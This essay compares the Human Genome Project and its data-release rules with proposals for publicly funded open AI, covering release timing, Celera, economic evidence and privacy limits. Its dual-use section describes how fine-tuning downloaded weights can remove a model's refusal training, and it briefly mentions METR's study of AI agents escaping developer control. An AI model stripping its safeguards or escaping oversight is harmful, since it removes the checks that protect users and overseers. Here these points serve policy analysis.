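# The Human Genome Project and the Bermuda Principles as models for AI openness and collaboration

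## What the Human Genome Project did and what the Bermuda Principles required

The Human Genome Project (HGP), funded by governments and charities, ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Laboratories in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and, from 1999, China produced the first reference sequence of the human genome, with which researchers can compare any person's DNA. Under the Bermuda Principles, which the project's scientists drew up in February 1996, HGP laboratories were to put human DNA sequence into the public domain as they produced it, preferably every day, without waiting to publish a paper on it. Some writers on AI policy now want a publicly funded international AI project that would share its data and models in the same spirit. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what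 the laboratories agreed to, why, and how closely they kept to it.

Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, launched the project, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, became the main funder of human sequencing in Britain. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the Principles, puts the combined share of the NIH and the Wellcome Trust at 90% of the human sequencing effort. Twenty centres took part, but four American centres and the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, England, generated the most sequence. Genome Biology (2003) named the Sanger Centre as the largest contributor.

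The $3 billion usually given as the project's cost is what the US Congress expected at the outset, in 1991 dollars, for work due to end in 2005. The NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) declared the project complete in April 2003, more than two years early and at a cost of $2.7 billion, according to its *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). This figure appears to cover only American spending, since NHGRI's FAQ, *The Human Genome Project*, gives the same amount as the cost to US taxpayers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page, human sequencing accounted for only a small fraction of the total, and the rest went to other organisms, studies of disease, new technology, computing and ethics. Annual American spending rose from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003.

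The White House's *Joint Proclamation by the Heads of Government of Six Countries* (2003) marked the end of the project and called the genome a "common inheritance". The sequence then covered 92% of the genome and had just under 400 gaps, the last of which another consortium closed in 2022, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. The DNA came from 20 people whose identities the project concealed, and one of them supplied 70% of it. This anonymity matters for the sharing rule, since Maxson Jones and colleagues count anonymous reference sequence among the data best suited to early release and patient records among the least suited.

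The planners also worried about what insurers and employers might do with genetic information. They reserved 3% of the budget at the start, and 5% from 1992, for research on ethical, legal and social implications, known as the ELSI programme. NHGRI, which funded the programme, says no large scientific project had set money aside in this way before. It also credits the research with model wording that many US states used in laws against genetic discrimination. More than 40 states had passed such laws by 2003.

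### The terms agreed in Bermuda

Biologists in the 1990s normally released their data when they published a paper on it, or sometimes later. The NIH and the Department of Energy had already shortened the wait for the HGP by giving their grantees, from the early 1990s, six months to deposit maps and sequences in public databases. In February 1996, with 99% of the human genome still to sequence, the Wellcome Trust brought about 50 scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda to plan the work. John Sulston, director of the Sanger Centre, and Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed a rule requiring much faster release. In the last session Sulston wrote the terms on a whiteboard while Waterston led the discussion.

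The terms follow the steps in sequencing DNA. A machine reads only short stretches at a time, so a computer finds overlaps between the readings and joins them into a longer piece, called a sequence assembly. Researchers measure its length in kilobases (kb), or thousands of letters. A fresh assembly contains gaps and misread letters. Staff then "finish" it by closing the gaps, correcting the errors and noting where known genes lie, which takes far more labour.

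Under Sulston's whiteboard text, laboratories were to release assemblies longer than 1 kb automatically on their own websites, preferably daily. This was the shortest length thought likely to be accurate. Once a sequence was finished and annotated, they were to submit it immediately to the public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan. The delegates also agreed that each large centre would declare which regions of the genome it meant to sequence. The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international coordinating body, would list these plans on its web page.

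The official wording was milder than what was written on the whiteboard. In its summary, which the U.S. Department of Energy reproduced in *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, HUGO asked for assemblies to be released "as soon as possible" and added that release would be automatic and daily "in some centres". The summary covered only large-scale centres funded "for the public good", and HUGO conceded that legal constraints might make compliance difficult for some of them.

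Delegates returned to Bermuda in 1997 and 1998 and revised the terms. In 1997 they raised the threshold for daily release to 2 kb (2,000 letters). That April, NHGRI made the principle a policy for its own grantees, who were to release assemblies of 2 kb or more within 24 hours of generating them (NHGRI, 2003). The institute's press release on the project's completion misdates the 2,000-letter threshold to 1996. The delegates at the 1997 meeting also agreed that finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 letters. To test this, centres would exchange raw data, reassemble one another's sequence and look for discrepancies.

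The delegates also limited centres' claims to regions of the genome. A centre could reserve a region for at most a year, and could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year. This prevented a slow centre from holding large parts of the genome just by promising to sequence them.

In February 1998 the delegates extended the rule from human DNA to that of all organisms. Guyer (1998), in *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, published their view that every publicly funded large-scale sequencing project should deposit its data immediately. They endorsed this as individual scientists, and Guyer, an NHGRI official, noted that it did not bind any funding agency.

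### Why daily release

Weekly or monthly release would also have been far quicker than journal publication. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the choice of daily release to the biologists who studied the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, including Sulston and Waterston. From the 1970s, these researchers divided the worm's anatomy among their laboratories and shared unpublished results at workshops and in a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, partly to avoid repeating one another's work. When Sulston and Waterston later mapped and sequenced the worm's genome on opposite sides of the Atlantic, each team needed the other's data to put the pieces together correctly.

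The St. Louis and Sanger centres kept unfinished sequence to themselves until 1993 because it was too unreliable. Early in 1994 they offered it to other worm biologists on request, and around the end of that year they moved to daily release, after better software had improved the first assemblies. Even these two centres did not always release data daily. A month before the first Bermuda meeting, St. Louis was posting its data nightly, but the Sanger Centre was posting weekly.

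Quality control and avoiding duplicated work mattered for the human genome as they had for the worm. Patents were a newer concern, because nobody had expected worm genes to be very profitable. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on large numbers of gene fragments of unknown function. The US patent office rejected the first applications and the NIH abandoned the effort in 1994, but by then several companies were pursuing similar claims. An inventor can patent only something new, which excludes a sequence already on a public website. Daily release therefore protected uncharacterised genes from such claims almost as soon as they were sequenced.

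Early release did not stop a company from working out what a gene does and patenting a test or drug based on it, and several delegates hoped companies would do so. American law also gave inventors a year after publication to file for a patent. Many other countries had no such grace period, so early release could prevent a laboratory from patenting a real invention there. This became a serious grievance in Germany and Japan.

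According to HUGO's summary, the delegates also wanted to prevent the large centres from "establishing a privileged position". These centres had most of the machines and public money, and if they had kept their sequence private for even a few months, they could have searched it for interesting genes before anyone else. Worm biologists had a similar custom, under which the central laboratories did not use their own data until everyone else could.

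These are all good reasons for speed, but none is a reason for 24 hours in particular. Delegates knew of mouse and human mapping projects that released data every 30 days and a plant genome project that did so every three months. Several asked why the HGP could not do the same.

### The dispute over raw data

Maynard Olson, a yeast geneticist at the University of Washington and an HGP grantee, boycotted the 1996 meeting. He had no plans to patent sequence and favoured open access, but he thought nobody should force a scientist into "real-time release of raw data". He later said that a laboratory needs more than a day to find out whether the machine was running properly and whether the technician knew what he was doing. He also thought the meeting had turned a technical question into a moral one.

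Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of The Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, made a related case in *Science* the same year. They warned against using or releasing results that had been neither peer reviewed nor thoroughly checked by the people who produced them. They objected to requiring nightly data release from every laboratory, including those without the staff and equipment of the largest centres, but did not mind if some centres chose to do it.

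Sulston replied that the critics had misunderstood what he was releasing. He said the daily data was "a prerelease" that people could use or ignore, and that it had no effect on the quality of the finished sequence. The Sanger Centre's website marked the data as incomplete, subject to error and to be used at the reader's own risk. This is a fair answer to the fear that someone would mistake a rough assembly for a finished one, but a weaker answer to the objection about compulsion, and on that point what happened later gave the critics more support. Some centres were still releasing data only quarterly in 1997, for technical reasons, and Maxson Jones and colleagues find that only a few ever kept to a daily schedule. Nearly all of them did release data before publication, at whatever pace they could manage.

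It is also unclear how many delegates supported the Principles in 1996. The session ended with a show of hands, and the project's newsletter, *Human Genome News*, reported a unanimous endorsement. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the HGP, wrote "endorsed unanimously" at one point in his notes and "I think we agreed" at another. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust remembered some dissent. Olson, who was not in the room, doubted that even a majority had been in favor. The delegates voted in a personal capacity because few of them could commit their governments, and the NIH and the Wellcome Trust had to press some foreign funders hard over the next two years.

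### The race with Celera

In May 1998 news broke that Venter was starting a company, later named Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the HGP. Adams, who was part of the plan, had attended the third Bermuda meeting three months earlier. According to Guyer, the delegates there agreed unanimously that delaying the release of even unfinished sequence "serves no useful purpose".

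The HGP's laboratories broke the genome into large pieces, mapped where each one belonged, and then sequenced each piece. Celera skipped the mapping and used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, in which machines read random fragments from the entire genome and computers fitted them together by their overlaps. The HGP's leaders had considered this approach and rejected it, mostly because they expected gaps and errors.

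Celera's terms of access also differed. The company intended to sell subscriptions to its database, patent a limited number of genes, and release data every three months. It did promise to make the raw sequence freely available, and *Genomics in the public domain* suggests a plausible motive besides goodwill, which is that other scientists could not judge a claim to have finished first unless they could inspect the data. Like anyone else, Celera could download everything the HGP released, and it incorporated the public sequence into its own assembly. How much it depended on that sequence was angrily disputed for years.

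There were soon calls to end federal funding for the HGP. At a hearing of the House Committee on Science in June 1998, Collins argued that Celera's plan to release data quarterly fell short of the HGP's 24-hour standard, and that Celera could abandon even quarterly release if its management or shareholders changed their minds. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding. In 1999 the HGP concentrated its sequencing in the five largest centres. It adopted the same new machines as Celera, aimed for a rough draft by 2001, and moved the date for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003.

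The public project and Celera announced a tie at the White House in June 2000 and published their drafts a day apart in 2001. *Science* printed Celera's paper even though the company kept the underlying data on its own website. *An open letter to bioinformatics researchers* had urged scientists to protest this arrangement. Its signatories accepted that a company may withhold unpublished data for commercial reasons, but held that anyone who publishes a genome must deposit it in the public databases without restrictions. Celera never did release its data quarterly, and most users who wanted more than a million letters of it had to buy an expensive subscription. The economist Heidi Williams has measured how this restriction affected later research.

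The two camps differed less on patents than the publicity suggested. HGP laboratories also produced gene patents, and Venter ended up with only 15 DNA patents from human genome sequencing, most of them from his time before Celera. The race improved the reputation of the Bermuda Principles more than it changed their content. They began as a working rule for checking data and dividing labour, and became the public project's best argument for continuing. Waterston doubted that they would have had the same impact without Celera.

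The rule also left a gap for shotgun sequencing, because it tied release to assemblies, which a shotgun project produces only at a late stage. From December 2000, NHGRI instead required producers to deposit their raw readings weekly, and in return it reserved for them the right to publish the first large-scale analysis. Users of the data began to contest that right in 2002. The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) describes a meeting of about 40 producers, users and funders of sequence data at Fort Lauderdale in January 2003. They reaffirmed the Principles, extended rapid release to other projects designed as shared resources, and gave each of the three groups its own responsibilities for making the system work. A meeting in Toronto extended prepublication release to further kinds of genomic and protein data. *Nature* published the meeting's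 report in September 2009, as the Sanger Institute's *Sparking debate on data and resource sharing* (2009) announced.

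## The case for an AI project modelled on the Human Genome Project

Two writers have set out at length how AI policy could follow the HGP. In *An AI for humanity* (2023), a talk to the European Commission, Martin Goodson proposed an international, publicly funded project to build an AI model that everyone could use. Goodson runs an AI start-up and once chaired the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (2024), an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral proposed a meeting like the one in Bermuda, at which governments and companies would agree on rules for AI and on how to keep it open. Coral heads the Open Technology Institute at New America, an American think tank.

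Goodson begins by arguing that AI has made human knowledge less valuable, citing studies from Stanford and MIT which found that AI assistants helped the least able and least experienced office workers most. Technology companies trained these systems on the work of human experts without asking them, and now charge for access. He thinks biologists faced a similar threat in the 1990s, when Celera sought commercial control of the genome and the HGP released its data free every day to prevent this. He likens OpenAI to Celera because both companies first promised to share and later became more closed.

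By 2023 Meta had released its Llama 2 model, and a state-funded laboratory in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon. Goodson took these as proof that open models could approach the best commercial ones, but thought only a coordinated international project would overtake them. He also did not want to depend on Meta, which had put a restrictive licence on the first Llama and relaxed it after an outcry. He admitted that a public model might not save any jobs. He hoped governments could redistribute some of the wealth from AI if it did not all go to one or two Silicon Valley companies, but he did not explain how giving a model away would raise the money.

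Coral argues against comparing AI with nuclear weapons, a comparison the heads of leading AI companies encouraged in 2023 with a public letter on the risk of extinction. She thinks it has led governments to stockpile resources in pursuit of national supremacy and made AI harder to regulate. Gene sequencing also frightened people, but countries developed it together. The meeting she proposes would set rules for releasing new large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She also wants the US Congress to fund a consortium of universities, national laboratories and companies, and she wants an open, public language model for civic institutions. She still relies partly on the nuclear comparison, since her other example of a useful meeting is the one at Pugwash in Nova Scotia, where scientists discussed nuclear weapons.

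The HGP combined public money, open release, international membership and a budget for ethics, and both writers want all four for AI. The four do not have to go together. A government can pay for a model and keep it secret, and Meta released Llama 2 without a public project behind it. Goodson wants many countries involved mainly because he thinks the work is too big for one laboratory, whereas Coral wants them involved so that they can agree on rules.

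On ethics, both cite the 5% of the budget that went to the ELSI programme. Goodson says the project settled all the important ethical issues "without drama", but disputes over gene patents were still going on in November 2012, when the US Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to patents on two human genes. The ELSI programme funded research and had no role in deciding whether a laboratory released a sequence, so it is a weak precedent for deciding whether to release an AI model. Goodson sees little need for such a decision, since he considers talk of existential risk a "smokescreen" put up by large technology companies.

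Other advocates of public AI have proposed projects based on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on the aircraft maker Airbus. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites these proposals and also identifies a problem with trying to copy the HGP by only releasing a model. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, need computing power to run and, usually, further training to be useful, whereas anyone with an ordinary computer could search the genome for a gene.

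Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for running and maintaining models as well as building them. They report that in May 2025 users were downloading one of Meta's Llama models about six million times a month, compared with 29,000 for a comparable model from OLMo, one of the non-commercial open projects they praise. So even a public project that released everything could have few users.

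### How well the history fits

Goodson has the order of events wrong. The Bermuda delegates were worried about patent claims when they agreed on daily release, but Celera did not exist until more than two years later. His account better fits the last years of the project, when daily release helped keep the sequence out of Celera's exclusive control.

It matters for his argument that the HGP came before Celera. By the time Celera appeared, the HGP had been running for eight years and already had its laboratories, funders and rule on sharing. A public AI project, by contrast, would start well behind the companies.

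The delegates endorsed the rule to release data within 24 hours only in a personal capacity, although Coral writes that governments agreed to it. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, some delegates feared that their institutions, funders or governments would not accept the rule. Scientists had written it for work they were already doing, and the agencies that paid for most of that work got the others to comply. The meeting Coral proposes would instead start with governments and companies that have no common funder.

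She also calls Celera's programme "complementary" to the HGP, though the two were racing each other. She does concede that AI lacks the clear endpoint the genome had. That difference weakens the comparison more than either historical error. The HGP could make Celera's data redundant by finishing the same sequence, but a public AI model that matched today's best commercial one would soon fall behind if its builders stopped there.

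### Evidence that open data helped research

The best evidence for openness comes from the race between Celera and the HGP. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, working paper, revised 2013) compared what researchers did with genes that Celera had sequenced first and with genes that were public from the start. Celera stopped sequencing when it published its draft in 2001. The HGP continued, and by 2003 it had resequenced every gene in Celera's draft and made the sequences public. Some genes were therefore available only on Celera's terms for up to two years.

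Those terms were fairly generous to academics, who could use the data free for non-commercial research. But users had to agree not to redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it needed a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the same genes would be free by 2003.

Of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, Celera had held 1,682. She compared these with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. For each gene she counted the papers published from 2001 to 2009 on its links to human traits and diseases. She also recorded whether scientists had established such a link, using both a looser and a stricter standard of certainty. Finally, she checked whether any laboratory in a widely used directory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene.

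| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Link to a trait, looser standard | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Link to a trait, stricter standard | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps probably exaggerate the harm. Some HGP laboratories had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the Huntington's disease gene, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. To correct for this, Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001 and for its position in the genome. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on Celera's genes increased in the first year they were public.

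Williams's cleanest test compares only Celera's genes with one another. The HGP released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the earlier literature on a gene did not predict the year of its release. The number of new papers per year soon evened out between the two groups, but in 2008 the genes released later were still less likely to have a known link to a trait. She could not rule out that the extra year of restriction had caused a permanent loss of a year's research.

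She puts the overall reduction in later research and products at 20 to 30%, but her individual estimates vary more widely. After her adjustments, the shortfall in diagnostic tests is a little over 20% of the average for all genes, and the shortfall in papers is 12 to 15%. The shortfall in papers rises to 45% when she follows the same genes over time.

Some of the lost research may have moved to other genes, which would make the total loss smaller. Williams also takes Celera's existence as given. If competition with Celera led the HGP to finish sooner, the company could have done more good than its restrictions did harm. She suggests that a lump-sum payment might have worked better than Celera's licences, and mentions a scheme in which a government buys out a company's rights and puts the data in the public domain. Neither Goodson nor Coral considers such a buyout for AI.

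The study supports free access over licensed access. It does not test whether releasing data after a day is better than releasing it after three months, so it is not evidence for the strictest part of the Bermuda Principles.

Patents seem to have mattered less than Celera's contracts. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) matched the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes already looked more valuable before being patented, which would distort a simple comparison. Sampat and Williams used two methods designed to deal with this and found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

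A plausible reason for the difference is that a patent application discloses the sequence for others to study, while Celera controlled access to the data itself. Celera's contracts also caused confusion, and one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. For AI, this suggests that the terms on which researchers can examine and alter a model may matter more than who owns it. But DNA data differs from a language model, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages to apply.

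### The claimed return of 141 to 1

Coral also says that the HGP returned $141 to the American economy for every dollar spent. The figure comes from Battelle (2011), a study by a research institute in Ohio. The Life Technologies Foundation, linked to a company that sold DNA sequencing machines, funded the study.

Battelle divided $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010 by the $5.6 billion that the US government spent on the HGP, both in 2010 dollars. The HGP's own spending accounted for only $16.8 billion of the output, including the business it brought to suppliers and the money that employees spent. Later federal spending on genomics accounted for another $21.5 billion. The other $758 billion, or 95% of the total, was the output of the whole American genomics industry from 1993 to 2010, including a share of drug companies' research and the same kinds of indirect spending.

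The ratio therefore credits the HGP with everything the industry did. Battelle justified this partly by interviewing leaders in the field, some of whom said there would be no industry without the project. They may be right, but a causal estimate would need to account for what the industry would have produced without the project, and Battelle had no measure of that. Battelle also counted the effects of $7.2 billion in later federal spending as a benefit but left the $7.2 billion out of the cost. Including it cuts the return to about 62 to 1.

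Economists objected to the method as soon as the study appeared. In *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, a news report from May 2011, Drake quotes Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University on the wages of the people who did the sequencing: "Those aren't the benefits, those are the costs". Weinberg accepted that the project was valuable but doubted that anyone could yet put a dollar figure on it. Martin Grueber, one of Battelle's researchers, defended the model as the best way to get an overall picture, but acknowledged that his team had not considered other uses for the money.

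Goodson gives an even larger return of nearly $1 trillion on about $4 billion. He probably took it from Battelle's 2013 update for an advocacy group, United for Medical Research. The Scientist reported the new total as $965 billion and noted that many analysts were unconvinced, partly because the calculation ignored other sources of investment. The $4 billion is roughly the cost of the HGP alone, whereas United for Medical Research (2013) put federal investment in genomics through 2012 at $14.5 billion. None of these figures separates the effect of open release from the effect of the spending, so they would be poor evidence for sharing AI models even if they were sound.

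### The Virtual Biology Initiative

Most other recent comparisons with the HGP are brief and tend to concern biological data. The Federation of American Scientists calls the HGP "a good analogy" for its proposal that the US government award grants of $10 million to $50 million for collecting and releasing open datasets. According to pharmaphorum's *Basecamp lifts veil on Trillion Gene Atlas genomics push*, a group of companies used the HGP only to convey the size of their plan to collect genetic data from more than 100 million species to train AI.

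A larger project has borrowed some of the HGP's methods as well as its name. The Virtual Biology Initiative aims to measure how cells of many types respond to drugs and other interventions, and to publish the results as open data for training AI. Scientists could then use the trained models to predict the outcome of an experiment before running it. Biohub, the research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, started the initiative in April 2026. By that October, the partners' commitments had reached $1.8 billion, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026).

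Some of this money had already been pledged or spent. Biohub pledged $500 million in April, mostly for new measuring technology. The US Department of Energy will spend more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta will together invest $300 million. The rest is more than $500 million that the US government has already spent on data held by the NIH. In its own announcement, NIH (2026) described its part as bringing existing datasets together and helping Biohub standardise them, and gave no dollar figure.

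The project still closely resembles the HGP. The same two American agencies are involved, many institutions are contributing to a shared resource, and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, formerly the Sanger Centre, is helping to plan the science. But companies and a private foundation are paying for much of it, and the only government money in the $1.8 billion is American. This funding might not satisfy Goodson, who did not want open AI to depend on Zuckerberg.

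The initiative is also much less ambitious than what Goodson and Coral want. Its partners have promised to share data about cells, which is close to what the HGP did. Open data does not by itself oblige companies to release the models they train on it, just as the HGP's daily releases did not oblige Celera to publish its own assembly.

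## The objection from dual use, and what could still be shared

The main objection to extending the Bermuda Principles to AI models is that a model can do harm more directly than a DNA sequence can. Both are dual-use, meaning people can use them for good or harm, but using a sequence for either takes far more work.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued against releasing the weights of some future models. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then, and thought the models of 2023 had probably not reached the most dangerous level of capability.

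### How a model differs from a genome

A reference genome describes human DNA, and anyone who wants to use it to cure or cause a disease still has years of laboratory work to do. Even by 2009, diagnostic tests used few of the genes in Williams's study. Model weights are closer to a finished tool. Someone who downloads them can use the model to write software the same day, for any purpose. The difference is one of degree, given Tan and colleagues' point about computing power, but a user can rent that power by the hour.

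Neither released model weights nor the HGP's published sequence can be taken back, but mistakes in the sequence mattered less because biologists who had downloaded a misread stretch of DNA wanted the corrected version as soon as it appeared. Seger and colleagues point out that when a developer corrects a dangerous flaw in a model, people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old version.

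Unlike a genome, an AI model also has safeguards that can be removed. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can also filter requests and ban users. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without those filters and fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new examples, until it no longer refuses. Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the developer never tested for. In 2023 Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this, so they thought a model that passed its safety tests before release might still be unsafe afterward.

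Some later work gives more reason for hope. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from models' training data instead of teaching the models to refuse. These models were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes, although they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

None of this rules out open release in general. Seger and colleagues thought some highly capable models would be too risky to release "at least initially", but might become safe to release later as society's defences improved. In the meantime, they recommended releasing models in stages, or giving approved researchers and auditors controlled access under stated conditions.

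### The marginal-risk reply

The best reply is that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to the harm people could already do. This added harm is called marginal risk. An early form of the argument appears in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019). In February 2019 OpenAI had withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and critics called the decision futile or a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that one reason for such scepticism is that another group will probably build and release the same thing anyway, but added that a delay can still help if it gives others time to prepare defences. OpenAI released the full model that November.

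OpenAI applied the marginal-risk test in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Its researchers fine-tuned one of them for dangerous tasks and concluded that it added little to what existing open models could do.

Results like this support releasing a model that trails others already available much more strongly than releasing one that leads. Goodson wanted a public project to overtake the best commercial models, and if it succeeded, the marginal-risk reply would no longer apply to its releases. The reply also becomes a problem when many developers rely on it in turn, because each release raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

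Supporters of openness also argue that it helps defenders. Seger and colleagues agreed that it does for ordinary software, because outsiders who can read the code find and fix its faults. But they expected the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models improved, because faults in a model take longer to study, often have no simple fix, and remain in every copy whose owner doesn't install the update.

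Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. In August, technology companies signed a public letter in which they predicted more, and more complicated, AI cyberattacks, but also wrote that AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Defenders do not necessarily need a model's weights for that, however. A few days later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

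This arrangement gives some defenders a head start, but it does not help the small hospitals and volunteer software projects that OpenAI has not chosen, which would benefit most from open weights. The marginal-risk reply therefore works well for most models but poorly for the few most capable ones, which a public project would most want to share.

### Genomics' own retreat from full openness

Biologists have had similar arguments about misuse, and they reached different answers for pathogens and for people.

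After the anthrax attacks of 2001, some Americans asked whether the genomes of dangerous microbes should stay public. The National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) concluded that they should, without restriction. The council argued that open access serves security better than restriction because it improves the ability to fight both bioterrorism and natural disease. The council drew partly on the views of working biologists, who had their own reasons to want access, but its argument was good when a sequence was of little use to anyone without laboratory skill.

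AI could weaken that argument, because a model trained on the right data might supply some of the skill. In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into tiers by how much they would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Most data would remain open, and controls would apply to a narrow class of new data on dangerous pathogens.

For human DNA, the difficulty was privacy. The HGP had largely avoided this by sequencing anonymous donors. Later studies collected DNA and medical histories from thousands of people, and the NIH put these individual records under controlled access from the start. It kept summary figures open, such as how common each DNA variant was among patients with a particular disease, because it did not seem possible to identify anyone from them.

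In August 2008, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *PLoS Genetics* that a study group's average genetic data can reveal whether a particular person took part. The investigator must already have that person's DNA profile. At each of many thousands of variants, the investigator checks whether the profile is closer to the study group's average or to the general population's. One variant reveals almost nothing, but a participant's profile tends to be slightly closer to the study group's average, and adding up these small differences across all the variants reveals that the person took part. If everyone in the group had the same disease, this also reveals the person's diagnosis.

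The NIH quickly moved its summary figures behind controlled access. In 2018, it decided that the risk was low for most studies and reopened most of the figures. An agency can loosen a restriction that proves too strict, but it cannot recover data that others have copied. This is a reason for caution with model weights too.

The controls on individual records have become stricter. Since January 2025, institutions that hold such records have had to meet a demanding federal security standard, according to the University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). In April 2025, the NIH barred institutions in six countries from its controlled-access databases, including Russia and China, which had been a partner in the HGP.

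One of the new limits applies directly to AI. The NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds researchers not to put controlled data into public AI tools, and prohibits them from sharing generative models trained on such data, or the models' parameters. The worry is that a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), the agency asked for ways to prevent this that would still allow wide use of the tools.

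In December 2025, NIH proposed a single policy for data about research participants (NIH, 2025). According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, genomic data would generally need controlled access. An institution could share it openly only if the law required this, or if the participants' consent allowed it and the institution judged the risk to be very low. This is nearly the reverse of the Bermuda default. The retreat from openness concerns data about individuals gathered since the HGP. The reference genome remains free to all, so the HGP's rule still works for the kind of data it covered.

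### The METR redactions

There are reasons to withhold information about AI besides privacy and weapons. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, shared test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

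According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. An outsider would need that analysis to judge how long the acceleration could last.

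The HGP released its data so that other laboratories could work faster. Anthropic gives the same effect as a reason for secrecy. If faster AI progress is dangerous, this is a real safety argument, but a company protecting its lead would also make it, and Anthropic called the information "highly commercially sensitive". In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya had warned that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. They thought an established process for deciding what to publish could prevent this.

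A British parliamentary committee has tested whether controlled access could settle the matter. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf a week later but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That request is hard to refuse on safety grounds, because a confidential copy need not reach any rival developer.

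METR's access was still useful. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic might not have given METR any access without the right to redact. Such studies are not always heavily redacted, either. Earlier in the year, four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said that, except where the report noted it, none of them had withheld anything important to its conclusions. That study was about the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control, so it probably gave rivals less to copy.

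### The cryptography restrictions

The case for secrecy is stronger when publication would expose a weakness that nobody has repaired. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

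Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, the remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" systems, which are built on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying their own move and now expect to finish it in the first half of 2027. A 24-hour release rule would have required them to publish the attacks many months before even they had replaced the affected systems.

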